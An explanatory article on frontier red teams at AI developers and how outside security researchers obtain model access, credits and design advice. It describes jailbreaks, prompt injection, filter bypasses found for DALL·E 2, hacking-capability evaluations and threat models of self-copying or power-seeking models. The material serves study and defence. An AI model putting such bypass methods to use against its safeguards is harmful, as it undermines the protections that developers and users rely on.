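# Frontier red teams at AI labs, and how outside security researchers obtain model access, credits and expert advice

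## What a frontier red team is and what outside researchers need

A frontier red team is a standing group inside an AI developer that tests the company's newest models for abilities that could cause severe harm. It mainly studies hacking, biology and autonomous action, in which a model completes many steps without a person directing it. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team with this name, and other developers, such as ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, give similar work to groups with other names. Security researchers at universities and elsewhere study many of the same abilities with much less money and access. Some get free model use, access to restricted models or expert advice from the companies whose models they study.

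### Where the name comes from

Red teaming began in armies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) attributes the term to the US military, which had some of its own people play the enemy in war games, with red standing for the Soviet Union. Both accounts can be true if the colours came from Prussia and the US military coined the term. After later intelligence failures, the US Army also began teaching officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans, and "red teaming" took on a looser meaning. A book review from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, notes that the term commonly means seeing a problem as an adversary would, but that the book's author,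 Zenko, uses it more broadly to include simulations, probes for weaknesses and alternative analysis.

Computer security adopted the narrower sense. Around 1972 to 1974, a "tiger team" from the US Air Force and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, broke the security of Multics, an early multi-user operating system. Someone who worked on the system recalls on Multicians, a website about its history, that the team came to a meeting and handed over the writer's password on a slip of paper. This was roughly a decade before the National Security Agency's red teams of the 1980s, where Majumdar and colleagues begin the computing part of their history.

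The official American definition of a *red team* is in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes a group authorised to imitate a possible adversary's attack on an organisation, so that the defenders learn which attacks succeed and which defences work. This authorisation distinguishes a red team from a real intruder, and outside researchers of AI models may not have it.

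In 2023 the AI companies wrote their own definition through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's paper *What is Red Teaming?* defines AI red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. This definition doesn't include an adversary, so someone who measures whether a model can write a working attack program is red teaming in the Forum's sense, whether or not a real attacker would work that way.

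Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) complain in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams rarely imitate realistic attackers and lack the formal rules of engagement and disclosure procedures that computer security developed over decades. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on traditional ones, which found almost no overlap. No paper on a traditional team reported an attack on an AI component, and no paper on an AI team reported the usual opening stages of a security engagement, such as agreeing its scope and scanning the target. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams should question a project from its conception, so testing a finished model comes too late. Their objection fits the history of red teaming, but a group that measures what a new model can do has to wait for the model. The lack of rules of engagement is a more practical problem, because without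 them nobody outside the company knows what testing is allowed.

### Four groups that share the name

Capabilities, outputs and infrastructure are very different things to attack, and at a large developer different people attack them.

The corporate security red team attacks the company itself. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Agent Engineer*, a job posting online in July 2026, is for someone to build AI agents that look for weaknesses in the company's cloud systems, web applications and staff computers. (An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can carry out many steps by itself.) A typical task is to find a flaw in an internal web application, prove that an intruder could use it, get the responsible engineers to fix it and then check the fix. Human specialists approve or reject dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Offensive Security* covers much the same targets,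 with staff simulating advanced attackers against the company's cloud, endpoints and servers. Any bank could use this kind of team too, since the work doesn't depend on a company's models being dangerous.

Product or safeguards red teams attack what the company sells. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. An engineer hired through Anthropic's job posting *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) would, for example, act as a criminal and carry out a full scheme that combines coordinated account manipulation, payment fraud and misuse of a product feature. The job also calls for experience with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its trained refusals, and with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads while working for someone else.

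The frontier red team tries to find out what a new model is capable of. Its questions, according to Heaton (2025) in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, include whether models can design bioweapons or speed up vaccine research, run massive cyberattacks or defend critical infrastructure, and improve themselves. The work starts with threat modelling, which means deciding what a dangerous model in a given field would have to be able to do. Team members then build dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, and run them on a large scale. For *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic worked with an outside firm, Pattern Labs, to test two new models on tasks ranging from capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak program to retrieve a hidden string, to simulated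 attacks on whole networks. Claude Opus 4, the stronger of the two, was markedly better at changing its approach when a first attempt failed. Some of the team's projects don't involve attacks. In one, described on the team's research blog, Claude managed a small automated shop in Anthropic's office for about a month.

External red teamers are outside experts whom a developer invites or pays to probe a model. OpenAI recruited 41 of them for GPT-4, beginning in August 2022, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months of 2023 working with biosecurity specialists to find out how much its model could help someone cause biological harm. It taught them to jailbreak the model and gave them a private interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools. Anthropic evidently thought that biology experts needed both special access and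 some coaching to measure the model properly.

In practice the groups overlap. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist*, a cyber role the company advertised in 2026, both measures how much the models would help a real attacker and tests whether the safeguards hold. Sorting red-team work by the question it answers is safer than sorting it by department. A finding that a model can write attack code is a measure of capability, which is different from a finding that the public product will write it for anyone who asks.

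### What outside researchers lack

Members of a frontier red team get most of the resources they need through their job. A doctoral student or an independent security researcher has to find each of these resources separately, usually starting with money.

Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and receive text back. They charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of a word in English. Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, and the reasoning text that many models generate before answering generally counts as output. A single question costs a few cents at most.

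Agents are far more expensive because a model keeps no memory between calls. The program that runs the agent has to resend the record so far at every step: the instructions, each command the model gave, and whatever the computer printed in reply. If the instructions take *s* tokens, each step adds *k* tokens to the record and the run lasts *n* steps, the total input is

*n* × *s* + *k* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

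The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long costs nearly four times as much. Suppose the instructions take 5,000 tokens and each of 100 steps adds 2,000, of which the model writes 500. The input comes to 10.4 million tokens and the output to 50,000. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, one run costs about $32. Many developers discount text that the model has just processed, which can reduce this considerably, but the researcher still pays for the accumulated record again at each step.

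Researchers also need to run each task several times, because a model's output is partly random and the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If the true success rate is 30 per cent, even ten attempts give an estimate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Rare successes matter too, because an attacker may need only one. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. A modest study with 50 tasks, ten attempts at each and three models needs 1,500 runs, which cost about $48,000 at the prices above. API credits, which are prepaid model use that a developer gives away or sells at a discount, are meant to cover such costs.

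A researcher who can pay for a study may still be unable to run it, because developers set rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens an account may send per minute. The imaginary study sends 15.6 billion input tokens. With a cap of 400,000 a minute, it would take 27 days of continuous running, and a mistake in the scoring could mean starting again. Projects inside the companies can be much larger. Anthropic's *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* (2026) lists among its sample projects tools that models use to find and patch vulnerabilities "using tens of trillions of tokens". Ten trillion tokens is more than 600 times what the whole imaginary study uses, and would cost an outside customer $30 million at $3 per million.

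The model may also refuse to help. Much security research involves doing what an attacker does, since the usual way to prove that a flaw is serious is to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Safeguards that block criminals will therefore block some of this work too. The OpenAI specialist has to test for "over refusal" as well as for jailbreaks, so the company treats such refusals as a fault to measure. Refusals waste researchers' time and can also distort their results. When a model with safeguards fails a hacking task, it may have been unable to do the task or may have refused, and a study that doesn't separate the two will understate what the model can do. One remedy is verified access, in which the developer checks who the users are and what they intend, then loosens the safeguards or gives them access to a restricted model. OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access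 for Cyber.

Researchers who can use only public models also start work after the developer has decided to release them, so their results come too late to affect that decision. Developers give pre-release access to external red teamers and to third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models or safety practices. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to internal systems, documents or staff.

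Researchers may also not know how to get full performance from a model. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the best performance a model is capable of, and it can change a result completely. The Frontier Red Team's blog at Anthropic reports that models without any special training in cybersecurity could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines once researchers gave them a new set of tools. A university group that tested the same models without such tools might have concluded that they could not. Heaton lists building software that will "squeeze the best possible performance from models" among the team's ordinary duties. Outsiders can learn much of this by trial and error, paying the token prices above, or they can get design advice, which is help from a lab's experts with a study's tasks, prompts, tools or scoring. One drawback of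 design advice is that the developer then helps shape a test of its own product.

Finally, outside researchers need permission, which a company's own testers have from their employer. An outsider who tries to jailbreak a model may be breaking the terms of use, and risks losing their account or, at worst, being sued. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its systems in good faith under stated rules. Developers have some reason to be careful about those rules. Sinha and colleagues point out that a small code change often fixes an ordinary software flaw, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so a published attack may keep working for a long time.

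A researcher who solves one of these problems can easily remain stuck on another. Credits are of little use if safeguards keep blocking the researcher's requests, and a researcher who can afford only three runs will get little out of a model without safeguards.

| What the researcher lacks | Arrangement that can meet the need |
|---|---|
| Money for model use | API credits, through a grant programme or a personal collaboration |
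| Rate limits high enough for repeated runs | A higher cap that the developer sets for the researcher's account |
| A model that does not refuse security tasks | Verified access, such as Trusted Access for Cyber |
| Access before release | Work as an external red teamer, third-party evaluator or embedded evaluator |
| Knowledge of how to get full performance | Design advice from the developer's experts |
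| Permission to test | A safe harbour, or a written agreement with the developer |

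## 2022 to 2023: invited experts and the first standing teams

Microsoft set up a permanent AI red team in 2018 to look for security flaws. But in 2022, a developer that wanted to know whether a new model could help someone make a weapon had to recruit outside experts for that test. By the end of 2023, both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to build permanent teams to test for such risks.

### The older security teams

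Microsoft's AI Red Team grew out of the company's existing red teams. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), it at first concentrated on ordinary security flaws and on evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a model misjudges it. For example, a fraudster might stretch the logo on a fake bank page so that a filter no longer recognises the page as a fake. In 2020 the company released Counterfit, a tool that automates security tests of AI systems. By August 2023, when Microsoft described the team's work, red teaming there also covered harmful content, such as text that glorifies violence. In addition to playing attackers, testers now played ordinary users who come across such content by accident.

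GPT-4 was a major reason for this change. Microsoft learned of the model in October 2022, and more than 20 of its specialists in law, policy, security and other fields probed it before the company had added any safeguards of its own. Microsoft also gave a few national security experts access and interviewed them afterwards. More than 50 people then tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on GPT-4, in weekly rounds. They started with a list of risks from the first exercise and found new ones, as Microsoft reported through the Frontier Model Forum.

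Google has had a general red team for more than a decade. It described its AI Red Team in July 2023 but did not say what year that team was founded. The AI team's job was to try attacks from published research on real Google products. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, list six kinds of attack, including prompt attacks, training data extraction and data poisoning. The team still has much the same job. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, argue that most AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product that can take actions or access sensitive information, and that a model by itself is rarely an attractive target. That view is reasonable for a team that defends products, but it is less helpful for biology, where the worry is what information a model contains and who might learn it.

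### Experts and crowdworkers

In early 2022, OpenAI invited outside experts to test DALL·E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions. They found that users could get past the safeguards against sexually explicit images with "visual synonyms", which are requests for innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

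Anthropic instead paid members of the public to attack its models that year. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker wrote a short description of a planned attack, then chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Conversations usually ended within four turns, and the worker then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour.

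Showing two replies gave each worker twice as many chances to catch a bad one. It also produced pairs of replies with a human judgement attached, which the researchers used to train a second model that scores how harmless a reply is. Two of the safeguards in the study relied on this score. The workers didn't know which assistant they were facing. There were four types, each in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model):

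- a plain language model;
- a model that had seen examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a model that drafted 16 replies and showed the two with the best harmlessness scores;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to earn high scores.

The workers made 38,961 attacks. The reinforcement-learning model became harder to attack as it got larger, while size made little difference to the other types. The model with 16 drafts was generally the hardest to attack, though often because it gave evasive answers. Showing a model examples of good conversation barely helped, although Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested it would. This is a good argument for using human attackers, who adapt when a first attempt fails.

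The study was much weaker as a measure of how dangerous the models were. Three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, and their agreement with each other and the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. About 50 workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and some reused a template that asked for an insult beginning with a particular letter, changing the letter each time. More importantly, Ganguli and colleagues couldn't tell whether the workers knew enough to judge some of the answers. If the assistant gave instructions for a bomb, a worker with no training in explosives could rate the attack a success without knowing whether the bomb would work. The researchers also saw no attempts to make the models write attack code, though the training data included Python. They suggested asking specialist organisations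 to test such areas.

OpenAI was already recruiting specialists for GPT-4. They tested early versions of the model, then later ones as the company added safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts their number at "over 50", but its acknowledgements name 41, the figure the Frontier Model Forum also gives. The larger number may include people who helped in other ways or preferred not to be named.

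The testers' work did change the model. One expert's prompt sought a home method for making a dangerous chemical, in language that anyone could follow. An early version of GPT-4 supplied the steps, and the version of March 2023 refused. OpenAI had collected extra training data to improve refusals of this kind. But the testers had no vote on the release, and the acknowledgements state that taking part was no endorsement of OpenAI's deployment plans or policies. A reader might otherwise take a list of respected names for a list of people who thought the model was safe to release. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) also names its external testers. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its risks and testing.)

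### The frontier threats project

Anthropic's 2023 biology project addressed the gap that the crowdworkers had left. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) does not name the biosecurity specialists but stresses the importance of working with people who have decades of experience. Before testing began, the specialists and Anthropic's staff worked out what information would be dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers would have to be to pose a danger. One alarming answer proves little, because building a biological weapon requires many correct pieces of information in sequence.

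The specialists found that the model could sometimes give accurate, detailed and useful information at an expert's level, though infrequently in most of the areas they studied. Larger models seemed more capable, and Anthropic expected access to tools to help them further. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work more than the internet alone could. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but growing fairly quickly, and that the risk could become real within two or three years.

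Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive. The specialists' 150 hours or so equal about four working weeks for one person, a short time for such a large subject. Anthropic still planned to measure the speed-up against a search engine, so its comparison with the internet seems to have rested mainly on expert judgement. The practical results were clearer. Changes to training made the model better at telling harmful biology questions from harmless ones, and filters made it harder to obtain a series of expert answers. Anthropic had already added both to its public model.

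The project also showed that occasional testing would not be enough, because Anthropic ended it with more experiments to run than it had at the start and would need to repeat them on every new generation of models. It therefore wanted automated tests based on the specialists' knowledge, which meant hiring engineers to build them. It announced that it was building a "frontier threats red teaming research team", apparently the beginning of today's Frontier Red Team. It also called for new, impartial organisations to carry out national security evaluations, and offered to support outside groups that wanted to do this work.

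### Commitments, teams and a network

Anthropic's announcement came on 26 July 2023, five days after seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at a White House event. Security Boulevard's *Google Launches Red Team to Secure AI Systems Against Attacks* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their commitments included "internal and external security testing" of their systems, with biosecurity and cybersecurity among the main risks. Anthropic had already finished its biology project, so the commitments can't have caused it, but they made a public promise of testing that a few companies were already doing by choice.

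OpenAI announced a comparable internal team, Preparedness, in October 2023. It studied risks including cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. The company also opened the Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts it could call on at different stages of a model's development, so it would not have to recruit a new group before each major release.

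Members could expect pay for their time on a project, but not steady work. OpenAI chose whom to call for each test, and a member might contribute as little as five to ten hours in a year. It looked for applicants from many countries with expertise in fields from chemistry to child safety and no conflicts of interest. They didn't need experience with AI. The main drawback for researchers was confidentiality, since members worked under non-disclosure agreements and some projects could stay secret indefinitely. They could still publish their other research, and OpenAI pointed out that it had published many red-team findings itself, but the company controlled what the public learned from a test.

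Joining the network was therefore a poor way to get access for an independent study. OpenAI directed people who wanted to run their own evaluations to its Researcher Access Program, which gives out API credits. Lama Ahmad led both the programme and OpenAI's red-teaming work, according to her biography in the OpenAI Forum's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024).

### How an OpenAI campaign works

Ahmad and her colleagues published the fullest description of OpenAI's method in November 2024. They call each exercise a campaign, meaning an effort to test one model, system or area of concern.

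A campaign begins with a threat model. OpenAI's staff ask who might cause harm, to whom and by what means. They then choose which areas to test first, because they know which abilities the company expects to have improved and what earlier tests found. Outside experts then narrow or widen that choice. In cybersecurity, for instance, testers might ask whether the model helps people find and exploit a software flaw faster or more cheaply, or enables less skilled people to do it.

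The threat model determines who the testers should be. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility of a model acting autonomously or seeking power. For DALL·E 3, a later image model, it was more concerned about misleading images and bias. The campaign for o1, a model released in 2024, covered jailbreaks, plans for real-world attacks, natural sciences and AI research itself, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

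OpenAI then chooses which version of the model to provide. This choice affects the results more than an outsider might expect, as the trade-offs that Ahmad and colleagues describe make clear:

| Version that testers receive | What they can study | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early signs of new abilities, in time to influence training | The model is harder to use and may not show its full abilities |
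| Before release, with some safeguards | Refusals, and abilities that come from later training | Its safety differs from that of the finished product |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Some of the filters and other protections around the model | It may lack the account enforcement and misuse detection of the public service |
| After release | The complete product, including its tools and monitoring | Users already have access |

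Tests of an early model without safeguards could understate its dangerous abilities, because the model may also lack the training that makes it useful. Ahmad and colleagues add that thorough elicitation may need deeper access than any of these four arrangements provides.

The lab then chooses the interface and instructions. Testers can send prompts in bulk through an API, while the ordinary chat product shows them what a user would see. OpenAI has also used special interfaces that display several answers side by side. Testers looking for unknown risks get a lot of freedom, while those checking a known risk may get a fixed threat model and a set format for their findings. A typical report contains the prompt and answer, the type of problem, and a severity rating with the tester's reasons for it. OpenAI's staff compare these reports with company policy. If no policy covers a problem, they have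 to decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

Finally, OpenAI turns some findings into repeatable tests. The DALL·E 3 testers found ways to get misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI took some of their prompts and had GPT-4 write many more like them. In DALL·E 3, a language model prepares each request for the image model, so OpenAI also used GPT-4 to check whether the language model had refused the forbidden requests or rewritten them sufficiently. Staff can run this kind of test on a new version without calling the experts back. Testers of GPT-4o, which can speak, found that it sometimes accidentally imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI built an evaluation to detect any departure from the approved voices.

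This conversion matters because human campaigns are slow and expensive, but an automated test covers only the kinds of problem that somebody has already found. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that repeated contact with disturbing material may harm testers, so they recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. They add that testers with their own research or business interests may gain an unfair advantage over others in their field by seeing a model early. Early access is valuable to researchers even when a confidentiality agreement prevents them from immediately using what they learn.

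### The "security theater" criticism

By the time OpenAI published this account, people commonly complained that red teaming was vague. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red teaming was "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes". The US executive order on AI of October 2023 mentioned the practice eight times, but its definition didn't specify who should take part, what resources they needed or what should happen to their findings.

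A comparison of six exercises, including Anthropic's crowdworker study and biology project and the tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, found that they differed in goals, testers, levels of access and what their organisers disclosed. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the six. They usually disclosed the cost of crowdworkers but not of experts. Teams with little time tended to return to harms that were easy to produce, which could leave more difficult ones untested.

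Feffer and colleagues' charge of "security theater" is narrower than the phrase suggests. They object to offering red teaming, as public documents define it, as an answer to every possible risk, and they think much of the public talk about it serves to calm regulators, but they accept that companies may do useful testing in private. Six cases can't prove a motive, and the researchers acknowledge that they could examine only what organisations had disclosed. But the lack of disclosure supports their main point, because outsiders who don't know the threat model, the version tested or the time allowed can infer very little about a model's safety from the fact that experts red-teamed it. They propose a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for fixing the problems.

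OpenAI's account of its campaigns answers many of these questions in general terms, explaining how the company chooses threats, testers and model versions, and how it uses the findings. Ahmad and colleagues cite the criticism, thank Feffer for feedback and agree that red teaming is no panacea. Microsoft's team has also become more specific. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each attack in terms of the system tested, the person the testers imitate, the methods, the weakness and the resulting harm. They also explain that the red team finds the problems and product teams develop the fixes.

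The later documents do less to address disclosure and consequences. Ahmad and colleagues list things that a developer "might choose to disclose", including the model version and the testers' backgrounds, so outsiders still depend on the company to decide what to disclose. They write that red teaming needs to be combined with risk thresholds set from outside and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks that testers discover. Their own method rates the severity of each finding, but no rating would oblige OpenAI to delay a release.

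## 2023 to 2026: how the red teams work and where they sit in their companies

Anthropic once delayed a release because of a red-team result. In February 2025, five members of its Frontier Red Team were at a conference in California when they learned that a controlled trial suggested an unreleased model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours going over the results in their hotel room and still weren't sure whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by ten days, according to a *TIME* investigation summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya.

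### A small team and its contractors

Logan Graham, a former adviser to the British prime minister, leads Anthropic's red team. In a CV for the US Congress, Graham (2025) dates his appointment to November 2022. So when Anthropic announced in July 2023 that it was building such a team, it was probably enlarging a very small one.

Anthropic's red team had 11 people by late 2024, according to a *Wall Street Journal* headline reproduced by the news aggregator Ben's Bites. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, put it at about 15 researchers in September 2025, including a bioengineering expert and three physicists. Graham's CV also lists "dozens of external contractors", so the team may well have had more contractors than staff.

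Among these outsiders, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) evaluated Claude 4 for Anthropic and GPT-5 for OpenAI. Sepal AI supplied participants for biology trials, and six security firms check the software flaws that Claude finds. A firm that works for several developers can compare their models, which is hard for a team inside one company. But it also depends on those developers for access and probably for much of its income, which gives it a reason to be tactful. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, was describing a client when he praised the Frontier Red Team in Goldman's article.

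### From a feared harm to a test

Heaton explains that small groups within the team specialise in autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Once a group has a threat model, it needs tasks that require the same abilities as the threat. An attack on a company's network, for example, involves exploring the network, breaking into one machine and moving from there to others. Capture-the-flag puzzles mostly test the break-in, so the team worked with Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of about 50 machines to test the whole sequence.

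Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) gives results from four model releases. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of the puzzles in Intercode, a public set written for high-school competitions, to solving nearly all of them. On Cybench, another public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the puzzles within five attempts, up from about 5 per cent for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. On the simulated networks, no model succeeded without the researchers' special tools, but with them Claude could reproduce an attack similar to a well-known theft of personal data from a credit agency.

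A model may have seen the solutions to public puzzles during training, so the team also wrote its own, and Claude's improvement held up on those too. Memorization has since become a larger problem. For a study Anthropic published in late 2026, researchers asked nine models to find 21 known flaws in four open-source projects, and separately asked each model what it could recall about the flaws without seeing the code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten flaws that were public by the end of 2024, but at most one of the eleven newer ones, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

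Claude Mythos 5.2 performed best, finding 15 of the 21 flaws. It found five of the nine that no model recognised and ten of the other twelve. Memory may explain part of that difference, although famous flaws may also be easier to find. The models had still improved, since the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none of the nine unrecognised flaws.

The same study illustrates elicitation well. It dealt with logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to keep. For example, banking software might have a rule that a transfer never changes the total amount of money. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 flaws by reviewing the code as an agent and 8 by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. When the researchers also told it the rule, it found 20 by reviewing the code and all 21 by writing proofs. Two other methods that combined the model with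 conventional testing tools found nothing without the rule.

Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. In one biology trial, some participants used a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Comparing the model with people

A model's test score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. The March 2025 report makes this comparison in biology, using a laboratory troubleshooting test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Within a year, Claude went from doing worse than leading virologists on this test to comfortably beating them. On other tests, it beat experts at planning DNA cloning and came close to them at understanding laboratory protocols, but remained worse at reading scientific figures.

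These tests measure knowledge, but a terrorist would also have to carry out a plan. Anthropic therefore ran small trials in which novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude's help and some with only the internet. The groups with Claude seemed to do better, but even the best plan written with its help contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Outside experts disagreed about how much the model had improved, and Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps. The trials were too small to be conclusive, and a written plan is little evidence of whether its author could do the laboratory work.

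To compare Claude's hacking skills with people's, the team entered it in competitions meant mainly for humans. The organisers had already recruited the human opponents, which saved the team that cost, and the puzzles were new, so Claude could not have memorised them. Anthropic reports results from seven competitions in 2025. Two were part of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), where student teams protect a network from live attackers.

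| Competition | Claude's place | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC Western qualifier, February | 10th of 28 | Defence only |
| PicoCTF, March | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human, March | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
| CCDC Western regional, March | 6th of 9 | Defence only |
| PlaidCTF, April | Not given | 0 |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Not given | 0 |
| Airbnb, June | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |

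Anthropic says Claude often finished in the top quarter. By these figures, it did so in three of the seven competitions. PicoCTF is for high-school students, and more than a third of the teams solved nothing. The two defensive results somewhat overstate Claude's ability, because the attackers went easier on it in the qualifier, and in the regional it didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras. Claude solved nothing in the two hardest competitions, though about 70 per cent of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing.

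The details of each competition are more useful than the rankings. At the Airbnb event, Claude solved 13 puzzles in the first hour and was in fourth place, but then solved only two more in two days. At Hack The Box, it started 32 minutes late because the researcher responsible was moving house. If it had started on time, it would have placed first among the eight AI teams instead of fourth. In PicoCTF, it progressed most slowly when a researcher copied puzzles into an ordinary chat window, and did much better with direct access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many hacking tools. In the CCDC regional, one server showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text. The animation filled Claude's working memory each time, and Claude lost track of its attempt to log in.

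At a later Hack The Box event in 2026, the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, and 33 of the top 100 teams had a registered AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. With so many teams combining people and AI, competitions are becoming a less reliable measure of what people can do without AI.

### From results to a release decision

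The team's results go to Anthropic's decision-makers through the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a more capable model needs stronger protection. Goldman reports that the team runs thousands of tests for this purpose. The team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, its first use of that level. The company strengthened its defences against theft of the model and added filters to block help with chemical and nuclear weapons. It called the step precautionary because it did not yet have firm proof of the danger.

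Governments also test models. The AI institutes of the United States and Britain tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release, and Anthropic used their findings when it chose the model's safety level. The US National Nuclear Security Administration runs its own tests of Claude in a classified setting, because Anthropic's staff could not properly handle nuclear weapons secrets. In the agency's first tests, the models did not reveal sensitive nuclear information. The agency later worked with Anthropic on a tool that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear topics.

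Anthropic argues that this preparation helps the company "move faster, not slower", because it plans tests and thresholds in advance and can then release models with confidence. The argument is reasonable, but a month earlier the worrying biology result had arrived close to a release, and the team had to work out in a hotel room what it meant. The March report describes a biology trial of the same model but doesn't mention the delay.

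### What the team had published by late 2026

Anthropic's red team started its own blog in 2025 for policymakers, civil society and other researchers. By late November 2026, Anthropic listed 38 posts by the team and tasked it with producing evidence of new risks and building prototype defences. Much of the recent work is defensive, and a lot of it concerns flaws in open-source software.

Before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the team put the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, to test how well it could find security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that it found more than 500 serious ones that nobody had reported. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the model needed no special tools or prompts. Claude models were soon finding possible flaws faster than people could check and fix them. By 2 November,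 they had found 37,966, according to Anthropic. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent as real, including some that other people had already reported or that maintainers might not think worth fixing. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, more than half of them without an outside check. The maintainers had fixed 629, or about one in eight.

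OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October 2026, sends Claude's reports directly to the maintainers who sign up, without a human checking them first. The maintainers decide which reports are correct and urgent. Professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates and one wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). The accuracy of the reports is therefore a smaller problem than the time maintainers need to handle them, and Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that can already deal with the serious flaws people report to them.

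The team has also tried to prove that software is free of certain flaws. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input of a given kind, whereas ordinary tests can try only some of them. With Theorem, a verification company, Anthropic had Claude turn existing tests into precise mathematical statements and prove them. The proofs establish that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries will not crash under stated conditions, and a separate program checked each proof, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"). The work uncovered hundreds of bugs. But the guarantees cover only the stated properties, and only simple programs for one type of processor in a model of the Linux operating system.

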